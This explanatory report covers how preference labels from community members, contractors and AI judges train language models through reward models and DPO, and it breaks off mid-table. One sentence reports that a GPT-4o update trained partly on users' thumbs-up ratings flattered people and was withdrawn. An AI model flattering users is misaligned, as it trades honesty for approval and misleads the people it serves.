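# Preference labels from community members in language model fine-tuning, and how their origin affects the model

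## What is a preference label, and how does it change a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict each token from the ones before it in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability, but it doesn't learn to reliably do what people ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more requests for stories.

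Fine-tuning is further training, on far less data, that changes how the model answers. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are good answers that people write and the model learns to imitate. Preference labels come next. A preference label is a recorded human judgement that one model answer to a prompt is better than another, or a rating or vote that someone has converted into such a judgement. Anyone whose judgement becomes a label is a labeller, paid or unpaid. Many labellers are members of the public, such as forum users who upvote, visitors to a site that compares chatbots, and people who press a thumbs-up button.

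Developers ask for comparisons partly because they are quick to make. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write an ideal one. Comparisons also suit qualities like tone or politeness, for which no single ideal answer exists. However, a comparison records only which answer won, not by how much or why.

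### The preference pair

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked several models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer.

That is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). The labeller may have known that Zuma had left office, thought the longer answer looked more careful, or welcomed the advice to check. The pair is the same in each case, and training uses only the pair.

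### From choices to a reward model

To learn from thousands of such pairs, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

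$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this probability, so choices show only how far apart two answers are, not how good either is in absolute terms.

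A reward model is a network that learns these scores from preference labels. Developers usually build one from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. They then train it to make this loss small:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

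Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pairs in the dataset. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer 1 point below. In the second case, training shifts the parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the labellers. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

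$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on answers that resemble the ones people judged; a language model that wanders too far can find text that scores well and reads badly.

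OpenAI first showed that training on preference labels could improve summaries. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

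The InstructGPT experiments also suggest how much a reward model learns about the particular people who label its data. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In one test, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, and 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on. The gap is small, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But one company had hired and trained them all for the same job, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be between groups that have less in common.

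### Direct preference optimization

RLHF keeps the labels at one remove: they train the reward model, and the reward model trains the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the middle step. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal tuned model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's score:

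$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But solve the equation for the score and you get

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the language model alone:

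$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to an answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the frozen copy's probability. Their ratio is how many times as likely the answer is now as when the stage began, and the log-ratio $g(y)$ is its logarithm. The loss uses the difference between the log-ratio of the preferred answer, $g(y_w)$, and that of the rejected one, $g(y_l)$. This difference is how much more the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the margin.

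We can compute the loss for the pair about the South African president with $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. At the first step, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and the margin is 0. The logistic function of 0 is one half, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 = 0.693$. Every pair in the dataset starts at this loss, however carefully the labeller chose.

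The update then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of the push on both is $\beta$ times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the margin grows:

| Gap between the two log-ratios | Margin (0.1 × gap) | Loss | $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
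| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A gap of 10 can come from small changes in the probability of each token. For example, it could mean that the preferred answer has become about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. Over an answer of 200 tokens, that is a change of roughly 2.5% per token.

In DPO, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect, while a pair it ranks wrongly gets the most weight. A label that contradicts most of the dataset can therefore keep a high weight even when it is outnumbered. When Rafailov and colleagues tried DPO without this weighting on Reddit summaries, the model repeated the word "when" over and over. With the weighting, DPO did slightly better than RLHF on the same task. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time,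 against 57% for RLHF's. Liu and colleagues still see a case for a separate reward model where labels are scarce.

Training on a preference label can make the answer the labeller chose less likely. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so it also falls if both become less likely and the rejected one drops further. If the preferred answer's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected answer's by 15, the gap is 10 and the loss is 0.313, the same as if the preferred answer had risen by 5 and the rejected one had fallen by 5. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell over a whole test set. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and reports cases where the lost probability went to answers opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

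### What the training record leaves out

Neither loss refers to the labeller, and the usual data record doesn't either. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes that record as a prompt, two answers, and a 0 or 1 for the choice. Some datasets also include an identifier for each labeller, but standard training ignores it, so shuffling the identifiers would produce exactly the same model. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption, which is that all labellers share one set of preferences. Whether pooling labels on that assumption does any harm depends on how much the groups differ.

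The missing information is the label's provenance, which is the record of who gave it and when, how they were recruited, what instructions they had, and which candidate answers (model outputs) they chose between. The labeller's name would be only part of this record, because other people have usually shaped a preference pair before the labeller sees it. A label's origin includes whoever wrote the prompt and whatever produced the candidate answers, as well as the person who chose. *AIR* (2025), a study of which features make preference data useful, similarly divides a dataset into instructions, response pairs and annotations.

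The origins of InstructGPT's preference labels are unusually well documented. Most of the prompts came from customers experimenting on OpenAI's website, many of them admitted from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. OpenAI's own models wrote the candidate answers. Contractors chose between the answers, following written instructions from the researchers, who also settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and their own, on prompts that customers chose to submit.

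Other datasets combine contributions from groups that never had any contact with each other. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the prompts came from public collections of chatbot conversations, the answers came from 17 models, and hired annotators compared the answers.

What a preference label means depends on the candidate answers. A labeller who dislikes both answers still has to pick one, and a label for the less bad of two evasive replies looks the same as a label for an excellent reply over a good one. Developers also tend to collect new comparisons on the latest version of the model, so early labellers influence which answers later ones choose between. Not knowing which model wrote the candidates can also complicate training. DPO needs a reference model, ideally the one that wrote the candidates. Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's public dialogue data, whose answers came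 from a large, unidentified model, so they had to build a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers.

### Community members, contractors, experts and AI judges

A community label is a preference label from a non-expert member of some public or group. It differs from a trained contractor's label more in whose standard the labeller applies than in pay. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and hired labellers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. They trained the labellers to agree with them, and the labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. A label produced this way is closer to the research team's opinion than to the labeller's own.

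*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the opposite instruction. The organisers told 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their individual opinion, and gave them no external rubric. These participants also came through a commercial data-labelling platform. Their labels count as community labels in this report, although a dataset that recorded only "paid annotator" would not distinguish them from OpenAI's contractors.

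Experts often write the preferred answer themselves instead of only choosing between two answers. In the dataset behind *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), an expert wrote the preferred answer in 4,899 of 5,386 pairs (91%), and the rejected answers came from models. Training on such pairs teaches the model what an expert would have written, which it can't learn from a choice between two machine answers.

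An AI judge is a language model that makes the comparison itself, often using a written set of principles. It can label far more pairs than people can, and two such models produced all the training labels in *AIR*. AI labels also have an origin, which includes the model, its version and the principles it used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these labels can pass on the judge's biases.

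### Where human labels fit in current training

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others in wide use. For mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and an AI judge scores the answer on each. Paid people are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that workers from data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, and says that post-training, the stage after pretraining, aims for the values in a written constitution.

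The developer decides how much the human signal counts in such a mixture. In some of the training runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a rule-based checker scored the mathematics prompts and a reward model scored the open-ended chat. The two scales didn't match, so the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the weighting problem by ranking answers first by whether they are verifiably correct and then by a preference-based model's score. A preference can therefore decide between two correct answers or two wrong ones, but it cannot rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

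## Which communities supply preference labels, and how are the labels collected?

Preference labels can come from upvotes, volunteer work, paid comparisons of answers, or posts that nobody took down. Each source has to be converted differently into pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and each leaves a different record of the labeller. Facts about the labeller that aren't recorded at this stage usually can't be recovered.

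### Forum votes

Members of Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, vote posts and comments up or down. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. A question with several replies resembles a prompt with several candidate answers, so researchers can turn years of old votes into preference labels without asking anyone for new ones. A team at Stanford used votes from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,563 pairs.

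The team couldn't simply call the comment with the higher score the winner. People who post early in a thread get more readers and more time to collect votes, so an early comment may lead for that reason alone. The team therefore kept a pair only when the winning comment had overcome this handicap. Comment A counts as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still has the higher score. If the earlier comment leads, the cause could be quality or exposure, and the pair is no use. (One line of the dataset's documentation puts the time order the wrong way round, but the rest of it makes clear that the winner is the later comment.)

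In one thread from the cooking subreddit, someone with ten pounds of raspberries asked how to break them down to the seeds. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another was about raspberry stains fading from a dress. In a copy of the documentation on DagsHub, a site that hosts machine-learning data, the enzyme reply has a score of 340 and the stain reply has 166. The question becomes the prompt. Because the enzyme reply was posted two seconds after the stain reply and has a higher score, it becomes the preferred answer and the stain reply becomes the rejected one.

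Suppose the thread had two more comments, one posted an hour before these two with a score of 500 and one posted an hour after them with a score of 200. Four comments make six possible pairs:

| Earlier comment | Later comment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First comment (500) | Stains (166) | No label, since the earlier one leads |
| First comment (500) | Enzyme (340) | No label |
| First comment (500) | Last comment (200) | No label |
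| Stains (166) | Enzyme (340) | Enzyme preferred, 2.05 times the score |
| Stains (166) | Last comment (200) | Last comment preferred, 1.20 times the score |
| Enzyme (340) | Last comment (200) | No label |

The comment with the most votes doesn't appear in the data. The first comment in a thread can never be a preferred answer, however good it is, because a preferred answer must have more votes than an earlier comment. The rule also ignores how much earlier that comment was posted. The stain comment's two-second head start can't explain much of a difference in votes, but if that comment had won by 340 to 166, the team would have discarded the pair.

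Some researchers also require a clear margin between the two scores. Stanford's documentation only recommends this to people who train on the data. In a test on the cooking subreddit, a model trained only on pairs with at least a twofold difference in score, and on no more than five pairs per post, was better at predicting closer votes. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) limits its own Reddit dataset, ComPRed, to pairs with at least a twofold difference. This rule would keep the enzyme pair but exclude the 200-to-166 pair.

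ComPRed is larger, with 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits, and has a different purpose. The Stanford team looked for forums where people ask for help and value useful answers, while Kumar and colleagues looked for forums that discuss similar things under different norms. For example, AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, but History takes similar questions and has no such rule. Slightly more than half of the training pairs come from 37 subreddits on gender and sexuality. Kumar and colleagues kept at most five pairs per thread and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

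Some of these votes are probably not judgements of helpfulness. The stain comment got a score of 166 without answering the question. Voters can also see the current score, and the Stanford team cites an experiment in which a high score made further upvotes more likely, so a score of 340 doesn't represent hundreds of independent opinions. The score also doesn't show how much people disagreed, since 339 upvotes with no downvotes give the same score as 839 upvotes with 500 downvotes.

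The datasets retain almost no information about the labellers beyond the name of the subreddit where they voted. The Stanford dataset keeps the time and score of each comment, along with identifiers for the post and comments, but no information about individual voters. Kumar and colleagues also discarded the identifiers of the people who wrote the posts and comments. According to survey research that the Stanford team cites, Reddit's users as a whole are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, but nobody has such figures for each subreddit.

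### Volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a project whose members built their own training data. More than 13,000 volunteers used a web app to write and label prompts, continue conversations as either the user or the assistant, label replies, and rank the assistant's replies. They completed over 625,000 of these tasks, producing more than 10,000 finished conversation trees, in which a message can have several replies and each reply can start its own branch.

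The preference labels come from the ranking step. Volunteers rank the replies to a message, and a developer can convert each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did with its contractors' rankings. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs. Other volunteers wrote the replies while playing the assistant, so a model trained on these pairs learns the community's preferences among replies that its own members thought to write.

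Unlike Reddit's voters, the volunteers knew they were contributing to a public dataset. But people who volunteer to build an open chatbot are an unusual group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists the project among those with unrepresentative labellers and describes the data as mostly English and Spanish. The public files contain no demographic data, but they include a pseudonymous identifier for each message's writer, so an outsider can find all the messages one person wrote. Individual volunteers' ranking choices can't be traced in the same way, because the project merged several volunteers' rankings into one.

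### Votes on a comparison site

LMArena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects comparisons from anyone who visits. The visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor then picks one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and the site reveals the models' names. Picking an answer produces a preference pair directly, without a rule about timing or margins.

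The site uses these votes mainly to rank models publicly. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula with one hidden score for each model, whereas a reward model would have a score for each answer. The votes can also serve as training data. The group that started the site released 33,000 of them in 2023, from about 13,000 IP addresses. Each record gives the conversation, the names of the two models, the vote, an anonymised user identifier, the detected language and the time. Unlike with Reddit data, a researcher can group votes by user and check which models wrote the candidates. The records don't include users' age, country or occupation.

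Visitors aren't paid, but they can use the models for free. They come because they are curious about chatbots or have a question, and they choose the prompts. A developer who converts the votes into pairs must also decide how to handle ties. The standard loss can't use ties, so the simplest option is to drop them, along with every vote that both answers were bad.

### Recruited members of the public

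For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of the previous section's example about the South African president, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in November and December 2023. They used Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Everyone first filled in a survey on their background (age, gender, work, education, ethnicity, religion and country) and on what they wanted from a chatbot. They also described their values in their own words. About 1,400 of them went on to talk to the models.

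The team asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four of 21 models replied. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

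Ratings convert easily into pairs. If someone rates four answers 80, 60, 60 and 15, the result is five pairs, because the tie yields none. The conversion loses the size of the difference, so 80 against 60 becomes the same kind of label as 80 against 15. Developers can treat those cases differently only if they have the original ratings, which can't be reconstructed from the pairs. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings also have a weakness, because one person's 60 may be another person's 80.

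In Britain and the United States, PRISM used samples matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere it ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated. PRISM instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from affecting the ratings, so the labels are about short answers. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the survey, which lets PRISM describe its labellers in far more detail than Reddit or LMArena does.

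Researchers at Meta collected the larger Community Alignment dataset in two waves during 2025. Its 3,603 labellers, who were told to follow their own opinion, made 233,319 comparisons. In each comparison, the labeller chose one of four answers, so pairing the chosen answer with each rejected one would give about 700,000 preference pairs. The median labeller completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what an individual likes. The labelling platform paid labellers between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

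The labellers worked partly on prompts the team had prepared and partly on prompts of their own. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prepared prompts. This allows an analysis of disagreement that PRISM doesn't, because when everybody writes a different prompt, it's hard to tell whether two people disagree or merely asked different things. Labellers also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

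All the candidate answers in Community Alignment came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. PRISM used 21, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that having many models adds little variety of values. The team gave everyday prompts to 21 models and drew four answers from each. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, such as an appeal to religious faith. The figure rose to 60% when the team asked models to write the four answers together and make them represent diverse values. The team used this method for Community Alignment because people can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. The first turn of each conversation had three such answers and one default answer, and later turns had four.

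The instructions were in English and the platform screened for some command of the language, so the dataset has no Brazilians or Italians who speak only their own language. The organisers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, including tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. The published data link choices to individual labellers, and a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within the five countries. Anthropic's older public dialogue data, however, contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 labellers, with no record of who made which.

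### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down inside products

People who press the thumbs-up button in a chatbot app are usually in the middle of another task. Each press gives the developer a rating of one answer, with no second answer for comparison.

Developers can train on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in several ways. They can fit a model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up and use its output as a reward. If a user dislikes an answer, asks for another and likes that one, the two answers form an ordinary preference pair. Some developers also collect pairs directly by occasionally showing users two answers and asking which is better. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), trains directly on single answers marked good or bad. In May 2025, OpenAI confirmed that thumbs from ChatGPT users had been part of the reward for a GPT-4o update, which it had withdrawn within days because the model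 flattered people.

When a product collects labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the labellers are the users who choose to press them. They follow no instructions, and a thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong, rude, too long or simply unwelcome. The company may be able to link each press to an account, and through it to the user's language, country and earlier conversations. Outsiders normally see none of this, so they can't check which users' ratings shaped a model or how much those ratings counted.

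### Acceptance without votes

Many communities never produce anything like a comparison. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to infer preferences from what a community keeps and engages with. They assume that acceptable replies resemble one another, so a reply that resembles many others is more likely to be one the community would prefer.

The method has four steps:

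1. Convert every post and reply from the community into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For a new prompt, find the 150 earlier prompts whose embeddings are nearest, and collect the replies they received.
3. Give each candidate answer a score for how densely those replies cluster around it.
4. Treat the candidate with the higher score as preferred and the other as rejected, then train with DPO in the usual way.

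The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate:

$$s(x \mid h) = \ln\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the prompt, $x$ is the candidate's embedding, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the embeddings of the $k$ collected replies, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. With $\sigma = 1$ and three replies, a candidate at distances 0.5, 1 and 1 from them has an average of 0.70 inside the brackets, and one at distances 2, 2 and 3 has an average of 0.09. The first becomes the preferred answer, although nobody has compared the two.

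Gerard and Volkova tested this on seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset, hiding the votes and checking how often the denser comment was also the one voters preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The density score's accuracy ranged from 57% in the cooking forum to 72% in AskHistorians, while a reward model trained on the votes was right 65% to 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven forums, the density score was right 64% of the time and the reward model 72%, so the method achieves a bit under two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that labels provide. It was more accurate where the votes were lopsided, and less accurate in all seven forums when it estimated density from random replies across the whole forum instead of replies to similar prompts.

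The pool of replies contained both the preferred and the rejected comments, so the score measured how typical a comment was for its context rather than acceptance itself. Typical comments are preferred more often than not, but an unusual answer that is better than all the others would score low, and a stale joke that everyone repeats would score high.

The density-guided method is intended for communities that have no labels, such as support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language groups that document a conflict. In tests on these communities, three AI judges preferred the density-guided models to models trained only to imitate the community's posts in 54% to 58% of cases, according to the results table. However, the accompanying text gives 58.8% for the Reddit support group, where the table gives 53.8%. The judges considered relevance and whether an answer sounded like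 the community, but an answer that sounds right in an eating disorder group can still do harm.

The members of these groups wrote to one another, often about an illness, and never agreed to have their posts define how a chatbot should speak. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance isn't consent or endorsement. They used public posts, worked with clinicians and had approval from an ethics board. They defend the method by arguing that rating sensitive material could distress members and that outside raters could misrepresent them. That is a fair objection to collecting ratings, but a project that doesn't ask members at all gives them no chance to refuse. The method also leaves out people who only read, people who left and people whose posts the moderators removed. Gerard and Volkova recommend consultation and, where feasible, a way to opt out, and they regard the method as a tool for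 analysis unless the community has consented.

The same objection applies less strongly to the Reddit vote datasets. The Stanford team collected its data under the site's general terms, without a direct agreement with Reddit, and the voters never heard about the collection.

### The sources side by side

| Source | How people came to take part | Pay | Size | Labeller identifier | Demographic data | Who wrote the candidate answers |
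|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | Voted on Reddit | None | 385,563 pairs | None | None; subreddit name only | Reddit users |
| ComPRed | Voted on Reddit | None | 1,371,271 training pairs | None | None; subreddit name only | Reddit users |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteered | None | Over 10,000 conversation trees | For writers, not for rankers | None | Volunteers |
| LMArena, 2023 release | Visited the site | None; free use of models | 33,000 votes | Anonymised | None; language of the conversation only | Competing models |
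| PRISM | Recruited through Prolific | £9 an hour | 27,172 rated turns | Pseudonymous | Full survey | 21 models |
| Community Alignment | Hired through a labelling platform | $28–90 an hour | 233,319 choices among four answers | Yes | Age, gender, ethnicity, country | One model, prompted for variety |
| Product thumbs | Used the product | None | Rarely public | Held by the company, if at all | Held by the company, if at all | The product's own model |
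| Density-guided method | Posted in a community | None | About 43,000 to 9.2 million posts per unlabelled community | None used | None; community name only | Reddit users, in the test against votes |

The dataset sizes aren't directly comparable. One label in the Stanford data may combine hundreds of votes, while one person's choice in Community Alignment yields up to three pairs. ComPRed has the most pairs, but it records nothing about the voters except the subreddit where they voted.

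### The closure of Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid online tasks, on September 30, 2026. It gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an October 2026 essay in *In These Times*, is an account of the shutdown by Krista Pawloski, who had worked on the site since 2008 and helped to lead a workers' organisation there. Pawloski wasn't surprised, because Amazon had for years let competitors such as Prolific, Appen and Mercor take its market.

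The closure of Mechanical Turk doesn't interrupt any of the sources in the table, since none of them depended on it for labellers. It matters more for older research, because anyone repeating a study that used the site's workers now has to recruit from a different pool, with different pay and screening. If the results change, the change in people could be the cause.

Some of those older labels may not have been human judgements. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers using AI to do their tasks. The workers in that study were writing summaries. Picking one of two answers is quicker, so the share for preference labels could well be lower. Workers on other platforms have the same chatbots and so face the same temptation.

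AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026) reports that transaction histories will remain available until January 28, 2027. Researchers who used the site and haven't saved their histories by then may lose their only record of which worker did which task, and when.

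## Do different communities prefer different answers?

Labels from different communities often favour different, and sometimes opposite, kinds of answer. For example, visitors to LMArena tend to vote against refusals, while the labellers of Anthropic's public dialogue data preferred them when the request was violent or illegal. But the two groups judged different answers to different prompts, so the difference in their labels may not come from a difference between the people.

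### How to find the preferences in a dataset

A reward model can predict which answer people will choose, but its scores don't explain the choice. Many researchers have therefore picked a few qualities in advance, such as length or politeness, and checked whether people prefer them, which misses any preference nobody thought to check. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the qualities from the data. They studied seven datasets, including Reddit votes, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment and Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF). They kept only English conversations and removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern advice, opinion and conversation rather than mathematics or code.

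They first looked for the ways in which paired answers tend to differ. They converted each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents the difference between the two answers, but people can't interpret it directly. So they trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a set of features, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the input from them. Theirs had 32 features and used about four per pair. With so few features, the network can rebuild its inputs well only if each feature stands for a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer having bullet points and the other having none. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the quality.

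At this stage, a feature is only a number. To describe it in words, the team gave a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked how the answers differed. A description might be "refuses user's request". A second model then marked which answer fitted the description better in each of 300 other pairs. The team kept a feature only if these marks correlated with its values, and about 20 of the 32 features passed on average.

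Finally, a regression estimates whether each feature predicts the labellers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are the weights that the regression estimates. The equation includes length because people often choose the longer answer. Without the length term, any feature typical of long answers would look like something people want.

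Movva and colleagues convert each $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is how much more often answer A wins when it has more of the feature than when B does, at equal length. On LMArena, the change for refusals is −31 percentage points. Since the order of the two answers is random, this means the refusing answer wins about 35% of the time and the other answer about 65%.

The features leave out part of what a reward model can learn. Averaged over five datasets, predictions based on them achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for LMArena, so a few describable qualities account for nearly everything the reward model could predict about those votes. It was only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features give a seriously incomplete list of what those labellers liked.

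Some evidence suggests that the features match people's reasons. Many Community Alignment labellers explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60% mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, while 33% mentioned at least one of four inactive features picked at random. The verbal descriptions of the features are less precise. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions has an effect of +5 points, while one described as a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions has an effect of −8. The two features must differ in a way the descriptions miss. Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying pairs before relying on a description, and they warn that a feature can predict a choice without causing it.

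### Where the datasets disagree

In most of the datasets, people prefer answers that are direct, stay on topic, and use headings and lists. In Community Alignment, answers gained 36 points for concrete, practical suggestions and lost 48 for using prose paragraphs instead of a list.

Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. Because each dataset had its own autoencoder, Movva and colleagues couldn't compare the features directly. Instead, they chose 12 qualities of general interest and had a language model mark which answer showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Reddit and LMArena often had opposite preferences to HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Jokes and an informal tone helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. In PRISM, informality had the largest effect of the 12 qualities. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms were popular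 on Reddit and unpopular in Community Alignment.

The effects on Reddit are fairly small. In the separate analysis of Reddit's own features, slang or informal language gained 7 points and a joke in place of advice gained 3. Jokes may do well because most Reddit voters aren't the person who asked. Someone with ten pounds of raspberries needs an answer, but other readers may be just as happy with a funny story. PRISM's participants, by contrast, were talking to the model themselves, often about a subject that mattered to them.

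The contrast over refusals is larger:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
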